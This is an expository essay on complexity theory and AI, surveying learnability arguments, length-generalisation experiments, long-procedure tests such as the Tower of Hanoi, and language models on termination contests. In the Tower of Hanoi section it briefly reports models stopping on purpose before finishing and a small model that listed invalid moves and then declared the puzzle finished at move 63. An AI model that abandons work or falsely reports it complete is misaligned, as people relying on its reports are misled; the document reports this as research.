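The extended Church–Turing thesis is a separate claim about efficiency. Copeland and Shagrir quote a version by Dorit Aharonov and Umesh Vazirani, in which a Turing machine with access to random bits can efficiently simulate "any reasonable computational model". "Efficiently" means with at most a polynomial slowdown, and "reasonable" roughly means that someone could in principle build the device. This claim is unrelated to the thesis of the same name that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen proposed for machines with advice.

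Quantum computers are the main challenge to the extended thesis. Their memory consists of qubits, and describing the state of n qubits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. A Turing machine can store these numbers and update them at every step, so quantum computers compute no new functions. But 300 qubits take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, as many as the impossible table had entries.

In 1994 Peter Shor described a quantum algorithm that factors whole numbers into primes in polynomial time. The best method Aaronson cites for ordinary computers takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of the number of digits, which is much faster than trying every divisor but still not polynomial. Copeland and Shagrir call Shor's algorithm a potential counterexample to the extended thesis, though a controversial one. Some computer scientists doubt that the quantum computer it requires is a physically reasonable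 machine. Nobody has proved, either, that ordinary computers can't factor numbers in polynomial time. If P equals NP, they can, and Shor's algorithm is not a counterexample.

Even if Shor's algorithm refutes the extended thesis, quantum computers don't make all hard problems easy. Aaronson reports strong evidence that factoring is not NP-complete, so a fast way to factor numbers probably wouldn't give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. For a search that can only test candidates one at a time, the best possible quantum method reduces the number of steps from 2ⁿ to about its square root. A 300-bit search would still take about 10⁴⁵ steps.

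### The case for complexity theory and its limits

Aaronson expects complexity to matter more to philosophy than computability does. The distinction between computable and uncomputable is too coarse for many purposes, because nearly every problem people want to solve is computable. The difference between n steps and 2n steps is too fine, because it depends on details of the technology. The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth avoids both problems.

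Aaronson gives the example of the largest known prime, which in 2011 was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also describes exactly one prime, and a program could find it by testing one number after another, yet nobody would say that we knew this larger prime. Both numbers are computable, so computability can't explain the difference. Aaronson suggests that we know the smaller prime because there is an efficient way to get from its description to its digits, while no comparable method is known for the larger one.

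An exponential method can be faster in practice than a polynomial one. Aaronson compares a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps with one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, where n is the length of the input. For an input of two symbols, the polynomial method already needs about 10³⁰¹⁰ steps, and the exponential method remains faster until the input has about 31 trillion symbols. In experience, efficient methods for real problems rarely have such large exponents, but no theorem guarantees this.

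Most results in complexity theory also concern the worst case. Finding out whether a formula is true on some row of its truth table is NP-complete, but for some kinds of formula a program can do it quickly. Suppose the formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, each with at most two parts, such as "p or q" or "not p or r". "p or q" means that if p is false, q must be true, and a program can follow such implications from one statement to the next. The conditions can all hold unless some statement implies its own negation and the negation implies the statement. Checking this for 300 statements takes well under a second.

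A more basic difficulty with applying complexity classes to finite systems is that every finite problem is in P, because the time to search a table of fixed size doesn't grow with n. Aaronson recognises that this applies to the Turing test, since human conversations have limited length. He replies that, to the extent that it makes sense to imagine longer and longer tests, we can ask whether the computation needed to pass them grows polynomially or exponentially. Penrose could have claimed that it grows exponentially, which would mean that no feasible program can imitate a person. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for that claim and little hope of proving it, since nobody has even proved that P differs from NP.

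### How large a network has to be

For a single input length, we can count the logic gates a circuit needs to compute a function. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, show that this count also puts an upper limit on the size of the neural network needed to compute the function. They replace each gate with a small network of ReLU neurons that computes the same operation. The resulting network has roughly the same shape as the circuit, and its size grows with the number of gates.

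For example, suppose we want to know whether 300 bits contain an odd number of 1s. A circuit can combine the bits one at a time, using an operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For bits x and y, three neurons are enough:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) − ReLU(x + y − 1))

If both bits are 0, this gives 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. If one is 1, it gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and if both are, it gives 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. Combining 300 bits takes 299 of these operations, or 897 neurons, while a table would need 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries. (This network gets deeper as the number of bits grows, so it doesn't conflict with the limits on circuits of fixed depth, such as those in TC⁰.)

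Savage proved that a circuit with at most about T² gates can do the work of T steps of a Turing machine, so any fast algorithm has a reasonably small circuit for each input length. For example, if a Turing machine takes 90,000 steps on 300-bit inputs, some circuit with about eight billion gates computes the same outputs. A neural network of comparable size can also compute them, and engineers have built much larger networks.

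Kratsios and colleagues also prove that every function on inputs of fixed precision has a network that computes it exactly. In the worst case, the network treats every possible input separately, as a lookup table does, and needs a number of parameters they call "wildly infeasible". For any yes-or-no question about B bits, roughly 5 × 2ᴮ parameters are enough, which is about 10⁹¹ for 300 bits. Most yes-or-no functions on 300 bits need at least about 10⁸⁹ parameters if each parameter has 16 bits, because N such parameters can be set in only 2¹⁶ᴺ ways and there are 2 to the power of 2³⁰⁰ functions to represent.

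Kratsios and colleagues conclude that neural networks can perform any reasoning task. This is true for finite tasks, but lookup tables can perform any finite task too. More usefully, they show that if a small circuit can solve a problem, so can a small network. This doesn't guarantee that training will find that network.

It is hard to prove that a particular problem in NP has no networks of polynomial size, because such a proof would also show that P and NP differ. If P equals NP, every problem in NP has circuits of polynomial size, and therefore networks of polynomial size.

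### Learning human behaviour from examples

The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program might be able to pass the Turing test, but that finding it might take exponential resources. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Their central result, which they say they have proved, is that creating a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, meaning the resources required become astronomical as situations get more complex.

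"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Dr Ingenia can also draw as many examples as needed of situations and how people behave in them, without errors or bias. The task is to find a program, no larger than a given size, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. "Slightly" means by at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the length of a situation's description. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, then with n = 1,000 and d = 1, the program needs to choose the human-like one only 50.1% of the time. The learning method is allowed to fail to find such a program most of the time.

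The proof shows that a fast learner would also solve a problem that is known to be hard:

1. Someone provides samples that pair an input x with a bit y. Either a small, efficient program predicts y perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is the case is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.
2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learner. We run it many times on these samples and test each program it produces on new ones.
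3. If the best program clearly beats guessing, we answer that a perfect program exists. If not, we answer that none does.

With enough repetitions, this procedure is almost always right. A fast learner would therefore lead to fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, and hardly any theorist expects such algorithms to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades can only be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately.

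Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof changes the problem. Dr Ingenia's data come from human behaviour, but the samples in step 1 can come from any distribution that a program can generate efficiently. A learner that works on human data might fail on those samples, in which case step 2 doesn't work. The proof shows that no fast learner handles every such distribution, which theorists already knew in broad terms, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

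Guerzhoy also points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet" would leave the mathematics unchanged. The same argument would show that learning to label ImageNet, a standard collection of images, is intractable, but neural networks have learned to do it. The argument would even apply to learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because the general satisfiability problem is NP-complete, when the formula may be an easy one whose conditions each have only two parts.

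This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human-like AI. The theorem also concerns what happens as n grows without limit, whereas people face situations of limited size, so even a correct result about growth would not settle whether the computation is infeasible at that size. The conclusion about decoys is especially doubtful because the standard in the theorem is so low, and language models predict what people write far better than chance.

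Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that people who call human-level AI inevitable need an argument that the search for it will succeed in a realistic time. The failure of the intractability proof is not such an argument.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. The repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. This bias suits photographs, and a learner whose bias suits human behaviour might likewise avoid the worst case.

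One possible repair starts from Turing's clerk. If people can carry out any algorithm by rote, then human behaviour includes the inputs and outputs of arbitrary algorithms, some of which, such as those used in cryptography, are very hard to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is limited. They would need pencil and paper, and if the training data include their written steps, the algorithm may be much easier to learn, as the cup problem was for Li and colleagues' transformers.

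## Experiments on trained models carrying out long procedures

A trained network may well make mistakes, unlike Turing's clerk, who never makes any, however long the calculation. We can't work out how often a network will make them from theorems about which weights exist. Researchers have measured this by training small networks on short inputs and testing them on longer ones, and by asking already trained language models to carry out procedures with many steps.

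### Longer inputs than in training

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 small networks on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the kind of memory they need. A finite automaton can determine whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. Reversing a string requires adding a stack, and writing a string out twice requires a tape. The training inputs had at most 40 symbols, and the test inputs had 41 to 500.

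The table gives the percentage of output symbols that each design got right on the longer inputs, in the best of ten training runs. Guessing gives 50%. An LSTM is a recurrent network that can also learn to count.

| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | LSTM | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s | finite automaton | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
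| Reverse a string | stack | 62 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Write a string twice | tape | 50 | 58 | 53 | 100 | 53 |
| Add binary numbers | tape | 50 | 56 | 53 | 100 | 54 |
| Multiply binary numbers | tape | 50 | 53 | 53 | 59 | 52 |

The recurrent designs mostly succeeded up to the level their memory allows. Transformers reached 90% on only two of the 15 tasks, one of which was sorting symbols. More training data didn't help the designs that failed.

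Delétang and colleagues also examined how some of the successful networks worked. On string reversal, the network with a stack pushed every symbol until the input ended and then popped them one by one, which is the correct algorithm. This is better evidence of a general method than a high score, because the scores only cover inputs of up to 500 symbols. But some successful networks became slightly less accurate as inputs got longer, because small numerical errors built up.

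The transformers probably failed because the numbers that mark positions take new values beyond position 40. For inputs of 150 symbols, activity in the first layer looked completely different from activity in training. In the main experiments, the networks also couldn't take their own output as input, so they had no chain of thought. The results are therefore weak evidence about language models that write down their steps. Delétang and colleagues add that suitable weights may exist even where a network failed, because training may not have found them.

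### Predicting where transformers succeed

The Chomsky hierarchy is a poor guide to what transformers can do. They failed on a task that a finite automaton can do but succeeded at sorting, which ranks much higher in the hierarchy. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made better predictions with C-RASP, the small programming language whose programs count positions and compare the counts. They extended it so that programs can also look at nearby symbols and check where a position falls in a repeating cycle, such as whether it is odd or even.

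Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150, counting an answer as correct only if every symbol was right. The tests included 17 sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of these sets and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 sets with C-RASP programs but failed on the rest.

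Two of these sets look almost the same. The first contains the strings of a's whose length is even, and a C-RASP program can recognise them by checking whether the last position is even. The second also allows b's anywhere in the string but still requires an even number of a's. A two-state automaton can recognise either set. With b's in the string, however, the position no longer indicates how many a's have come before. No C-RASP program can recognise the second set, and transformers fail on it.

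Copying shows a similar contrast. If no symbol occurs twice, a transformer can look back at the original string, find the symbol it has just written, and write the one that follows. If symbols repeat, this rule is ambiguous, and transformers trained on short strings had difficulty copying longer ones.

Zetzsche and colleagues call this framework the most predictive account of length generalisation they know of. But transformers failed on their task with a limited, even number of a's, although it has a C-RASP program. Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner succeeds once its examples are long enough, but no program can compute a sufficient length for every C-RASP task.

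### Language models in the clerk's place

A trained language model can be tested on a new procedure without further training, because a prompt can describe the procedure in words. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses tag systems, which Post invented. In the kind used there, each letter has one rule. At each step, we read the first letter of a string, add the letters given by that letter's rule to the end, and delete the first two letters. Suppose the rules include B → D, C → EEEDD and E → D. Then BAEEC becomes EECD, then CDD, then DEEEDD. These simple systems can compute every computable function.

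Each model had to write out up to 30 steps for each of 100 systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on 94 of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 69 and GPT-4.1 on 26. Gemini did about as well with symbols such as @ and % as with letters, which suggests that it applied the rules rather than relying on familiar patterns of text. Wu and colleagues then had Gemini continue for up to 1,000 steps on ten systems. Its first mistake came at step 16 in the worst case and at step 683 in the best.

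Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, tested models on 116 randomly generated Turing machines with two, four or eight states, all of which halt after 8 to 128 steps. The prompt explained how to carry out one step of any machine. The software asked for one step at a time, compared each new tape with the correct one, and ended the run at the first mistake.

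Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, ahead of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. From step 60 onwards, fewer than 25% of its runs were still free of mistakes. This does not mean, as Lima and colleagues interpret it, that the model got only about a quarter of the steps right. If each step is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ. For this to be 25% after 60 steps, p must be about 97.7%, or roughly one wrong step in 44.

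High accuracy on single steps is therefore not enough for long procedures. With 99.9% accuracy per step, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of having no mistakes, and a run of 10,000 steps has about one chance in 22,000. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows runs about ten times as long at the same risk.

These figures don't describe the best systems of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from June 2025, and the newest of the four models from April 2026. Lima and colleagues also left nearly all settings at their defaults, because they wanted to test what an ordinary user gets.

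They present the experiment as a test of the claim that language models with a chain of thought are Turing-complete, but no such experiment can test that claim. Success doesn't establish Turing-completeness, because a finite automaton with a large enough table could also pass, whether the runs have 128 steps or a million. Failure doesn't refute it either, because the theorems establish only that suitable weights exist, not that Gemini has them. Gemini itself might succeed with another prompt or context manager.

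Schuurmans checked every rule that his system applies, while Wu et al. and Lima et al. tested samples. Their tests measure how reliably one model, with one prompt and one set of settings, carries out one kind of procedure up to a certain length. Anyone giving a model a 500-step job needs this information, which can't be inferred from Turing-completeness.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about long procedures concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

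In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked models to list all the moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They tested models trained to write long chains of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude almost always solved the puzzle with five disks and almost never with eight or more. The other models' accuracy also fell to near zero beyond some size. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt made no difference. As the puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models may face fundamental limits.

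Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the experiment's design. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study have no solution, but the researchers still marked models as failing them. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped on purpose, and one wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

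The objection about river crossing is decisive for those puzzles, but the explanation for the Tower of Hanoi is weaker. Lawsen calculates that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve the puzzle with 12 disks, yet most models failed before reaching nine. Lawsen infers that the models stopped earlier than they had to, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests something similar about Gemini 2.5 Pro. But stopping early can't explain why Claude, with 12 disks, made a wrong move before its 50th move.

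Lawsen tested whether models can state an effective method by writing a program, while Shojaee and colleagues tested whether they can carry one out by making the moves themselves. A model that can run its own programs only needs to be able to state the method here.

Ordinary small mistakes could explain much of the collapse. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, even a constant error rate makes success drop suddenly:

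| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports evidence for this explanation. It used ten disks with shuffled labels, so that models couldn't recall a published solution. It also gave them a simple rule for choosing which disk to move, which was to write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. As the number of moves increased, accuracy fell in the way expected if small random errors accumulate.

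Extra disks also seem to make each move less reliable, so a constant error rate can't fully explain the failures. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12. Mistakes are also not independent, because a wrong move changes the position that every later move starts from. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model that went wrong at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. Its output listed invalid moves for another 40 steps and then marked the puzzle as finished at move 63, although the puzzle takes 127 moves.

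### Splitting the work

One remedy is to give the model a single step at a time and let other software keep track of the results. Qiao and colleagues tried this on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, a model received the whole expression and answered in a single response. In the other, an agent repeated four actions:

1. The model chooses the next operator. For 2 + 3 × 4, it should choose the multiplication sign.
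2. A tool fetches that operator and the numbers on either side of it, giving 3 × 4.
3. The model calculates the result, 12.
4. Another tool puts the result back, so the stored expression becomes 2 + 12.

The tools did no arithmetic and never indicated whether an answer was right. On expressions with 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than the single response by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. Over all 1,300 expressions, GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 83.4%. Its mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but failures caused by badly formatted or unfinished output rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions the agent sometimes did worse than the single response, because it calls the model twice for every operator and any of these calls can go wrong.

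Qiao and colleagues offer the experiment as support for their theorems about single models and agents. The results agree with the theorems, but the proof that a fixed-precision model must fail at arithmetic concerns enormously longer inputs, so it can't explain mistakes on expressions with 30 operators. Splitting the work across calls more likely helps because the model has less to keep track of in each one.

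Lima and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict this, because their models did better when they could see all their earlier steps than when they saw only the current tape. Lima and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps served as worked examples. *LEAD* (2026), by contrast, tests a method that hides earlier steps of the Tower of Hanoi from the model, so that old mistakes can't lead to new ones. Both ideas may be right, because Lima and colleagues ended every run at the first mistake, so the earlier steps their models saw were all correct.

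Splitting a task doesn't by itself stop errors from adding up, because every step still has to be right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, therefore added voting. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a long chain of thought, on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The software repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

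If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9%, this gives the following chances of completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake:

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly. GPT-4.1 mini still made mistakes on single votes, but the voting removed them. This result also answers the claim by Wu and colleagues that a model such as Gemini "inevitably fails" as the number of steps grows, because it is statistical. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each vote is correct 99.9% of the time, a task a thousand times as long needs a lead of just one more vote.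 Any fixed lead would eventually fail on a long enough task, but the software could keep the total risk small by slowly raising the lead during the run.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step and the votes don't share the same mistake. Most of the million steps met these conditions easily, but one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found an error rate of around 10% in answers longer than 700 tokens, compared with about 0.1% in shorter ones. They therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers before counting votes, which made it rarer for the first two votes on a step to both be wrong.

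People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the model only had to carry out instructions. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do the same job almost instantly, but they wanted to find out how far a language model's own work can extend. Their method requires someone to divide the task into small steps first, and they leave open how a system could find a good division by itself.

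## AI systems at work on undecidable and open problems

A model that follows the known strategy for the Tower of Hanoi without mistakes will solve the puzzle, but no strategy solves the halting problem for every program. Programmers still need to know whether their programs will stop, and competitions between tools that try to determine this have run for over twenty years. Researchers have now given the same task to language models.

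### Language models in a termination contest

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual contest for software verification tools. About two thirds of the programs stop on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. For each program, a model had to answer "terminates", "runs forever" or "unknown".

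One of the programs takes an integer i and, as long as i is negative, repeatedly adds 1 to it unless i is −5. If i starts at −3, it rises to 0 and the program stops, but if i starts at −8, it rises to −5 and stays there, so the program runs forever.

An answer of "runs forever" needs a witness, a graph of a path through the program that ends in an endless loop. Separate software checks the witness. In the example, the endless loop must be the one that leaves i unchanged. CWM, an open-weight model, correctly predicted that the program runs forever whenever i is −5 or less, but one of its witnesses had a loop that adds 1 to i on each pass. That loop can't continue forever with i negative, so the witness was invalid.

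The contest scores each answer as follows:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Runs forever", correct, with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Runs forever", correct, with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Runs forever", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

With these scores, answering "terminates" raises a system's expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 17, or about 6%. A system that always gave this answer would lose nearly ten points per program on average.

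Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model and drew ten of them at random. If those ten agreed, ignoring any "unknown", their shared verdict became the model's final answer, and if they disagreed, the final answer was "unknown". They compared the results with those of the three best tools from the contest, where the highest possible score was 4,079.

| System | Score with one answer | Score with ten votes | Valid witnesses among correct "runs forever" verdicts |
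|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON (contest winner) | 3,685 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| UAutomizer (second) | 3,334 | – | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| AProVE (third) | 2,219 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

With ten votes, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have finished behind only PROTON. Voting helped the weaker models most, because it turned many heavily penalized mistakes into abstentions. GPT-5 had less to gain, since its votes conflicted on only about 3% of programs.

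The comparison with the tools is rough. Each tool had 15 minutes on four processor cores, while the models ran on different hardware without a matching limit. But Sultan and colleagues used only one witness checker, whereas the contest accepts a witness if any of several checkers approves it. This may have lowered the models' scores. Both leading models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

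GPT-5 was weakest at producing witnesses, failing to provide a valid one for nearly 60% of its correct "runs forever" verdicts. If every program counted equally, these failures would account for about 470 of the 559 points by which GPT-5 fell short of the maximum. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but described a path that the program can't follow forever. The contest requires no evidence for "terminates" verdicts, so anyone who doubts one has to redo the analysis.

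Every model also scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly classified as terminating averaged about 13,500 tokens, compared with about 4,400 for those it correctly classified as terminating. It made hardly any mistakes on the contest's simple loops and recursive functions, but failed on 15% of one group of multithreaded programs. *CWM* (2025) describes an easier test on programs translated into Python, in which CWM and Qwen3 were right about 94% of the time on the first attempt.

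The contest programs and their answers are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely, partly because so many witnesses were invalid. This is weak evidence, since a model that had memorised only the verdicts would also give invalid witnesses. Their smaller test is more convincing because it required answers in a format they believe isn't available online. They took 40 short programs that run forever on some inputs and asked for the exact condition that defines those inputs, such as "i is at most −5". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct condition on the first attempt 87% of the time.

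### Why the scores don't conflict with Turing's theorem

The halting theorem rules out only an algorithm that always answers and is never wrong. GPT-5 with ten votes sometimes answers "unknown" and is sometimes wrong, so its results don't contradict the theorem. The contest also has finitely many programs, so a table of 2,328 verdicts and the necessary witnesses would get the maximum score.

The contest also uses only programs already known to stop or to run forever. It can't include a program that searches for a counterexample to an open conjecture, because no one could mark the answers.

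Sultan and colleagues note that language models rival the best tools on halting, which is undecidable, although earlier studies found them behind the best tools on decidable problems such as satisfiability (whether some assignment of truth values makes a formula true). They suggest that the design of the tests may partly explain the difference. This is probably right, because the undecidability of halting in general doesn't determine how hard it is to decide for 2,328 chosen programs. A satisfiability problem with thousands of variables can be much harder than finding out whether a short loop ends.

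If we fix the random choices, the usual proof of the theorem gives a program that defeats GPT-5 with ten votes. The program runs the voting system on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the system predicts. But its text would have to include GPT-5, which would make it far too long for GPT-5's context window. The theorem guarantees that the system fails on some program, but in practice it fails on ordinary programs with many lines or several threads.

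### From a verdict to a checked proof

A proof that a loop terminates usually depends on a measure, which is a formula whose value is a non-negative whole number that gets smaller on every pass through the loop. A whole number can't keep getting smaller forever without going below zero, so the loop must end.

Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, give the example of a function that starts with two whole numbers, x and y. If x is negative, it stops. Otherwise it replaces x with x + y and y with y − 1, and starts again. Since x may grow for a long time first, it isn't obvious that the function always stops. The measure (y + 1)² + 2x settles the question, because it falls by exactly 1 at each round:

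| Round | x | y | (y + 1)² + 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 6 | −1 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | −2 | 11 |
| 6 | 3 | −3 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | −4 | 9 |
| 8 | −4 | −5 | stops |

Finding such a formula takes some ingenuity, but checking it is routine algebra. Medley and Manolios therefore had two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, propose measures and the theorem prover ACL2s check them. If a measure failed, the prover returned a counterexample or an error message and the model tried again. To guard against memorisation, they built hundreds of new functions by combining ones from a university course and past termination competitions.

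Their simplest combination joins two functions with a switch that determines which one runs. The sum of the two functions' measures is a measure for the combined function. gpt-oss-120b often failed on the combination even when it could handle both parts separately, and explaining the trick in the prompt made little difference. On hard problems it sometimes repeated almost the same reasoning until its context window was full. In one case it tried adding 3,121 to a formula, then 3,122, then 3,123.

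The ACL2s prover could already split a function into its separate loops. In the best arrangement, the prover did the splitting, the model proposed a measure for each loop the prover couldn't handle, and the prover assembled the complete proof. This solved 39% more problems than the better model did with only the prover's feedback, and more than three times as many as the prover's built-in analysis did.

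Medley and Manolios criticise Sultan and colleagues for not requiring proofs of termination and for using public problems. Both criticisms are fair, though Medley and Manolios used smaller models, and their functions were shorter than many of the contest programs. They also mention a preliminary experiment in which GPT-5 found a witness of non-termination for a problem that no entrant in a 2025 termination competition had solved.

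When the prover accepts a measure, nobody has to trust the model. If the prover is sound, the combined system never wrongly reports that a function terminates. But it must sometimes fail to answer, because no sound prover can prove termination for every function that always terminates. A better model only helps find more of the proofs that the prover's rules allow.

### Deciding halting for almost every program

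Programs whose halting is hard to determine may be rare, and Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that they are rare in one model of computation. The model uses Turing machines with n states and two symbols, on a tape that has a left end but no right end. The machine starts on the leftmost square, and if it tries to move left from there, it falls off the tape and the calculation ends without halting properly.

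Their algorithm runs a machine until it halts, falls off the tape or repeats a state. It answers in the first two cases and stops without an answer in the third. The proportion of machines for which it answers approaches 100% as n grows.

This works because we can think of a random machine as filling in its table by coin tosses. As long as each state is new, the machine is equally likely to move left or right, so it falls off the edge of the tape at the first step with probability one half. If n is large enough that repeated states are unlikely, the probability that it falls off within 100 steps is about 92%. A random walk of this kind eventually reaches the edge with probability 1, and a machine with more states can walk further before it repeats one.

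The algorithm succeeds by detecting machines that fall off the tape almost at once. On a two-way tape, which has no ends and is an equally common model, a machine cannot fall off, so the proof fails. Both kinds of machine compute the same functions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. For a two-way tape, they proved only that an algorithm can decide halting for at least about 13.5% of machines, those with no instruction that leads to the halt state. They left open whether an algorithm can always do so for a majority.

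They also note that if every text counted as a C++ program, almost all programs would contain errors that keep them from running, so halting would again be easy to decide for almost all of them. People don't write programs at random, so neither result indicates how often a checker will succeed on real software.

### The Busy Beaver function

Researchers can also find the hard cases by starting with the smallest machines and working upwards. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a small machine can run before it halts. One version of his Busy Beaver function, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and the symbols 0 and 1 can take before halting, if it starts on a tape full of 0s.

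S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. No program computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could decide whether any such machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine that hasn't halted by then never will. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same argument applies to any function that is at least as large as S(n) everywhere, so S grows faster than every computable function. But each value is an ordinary whole number, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

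In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Its whole table is short:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, go to B | write 1, left, go to C |
| B | write 1, right, go to C | write 1, right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, right, go to D | write 0, left, go to E |
| D | write 1, left, go to A | write 1, left, stay in D |
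| E | halt | write 0, left, go to A |

Proving that S(5) is 47,176,870 required showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. The logician Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever do this. An online group, most of whose members had no academic post, finished the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

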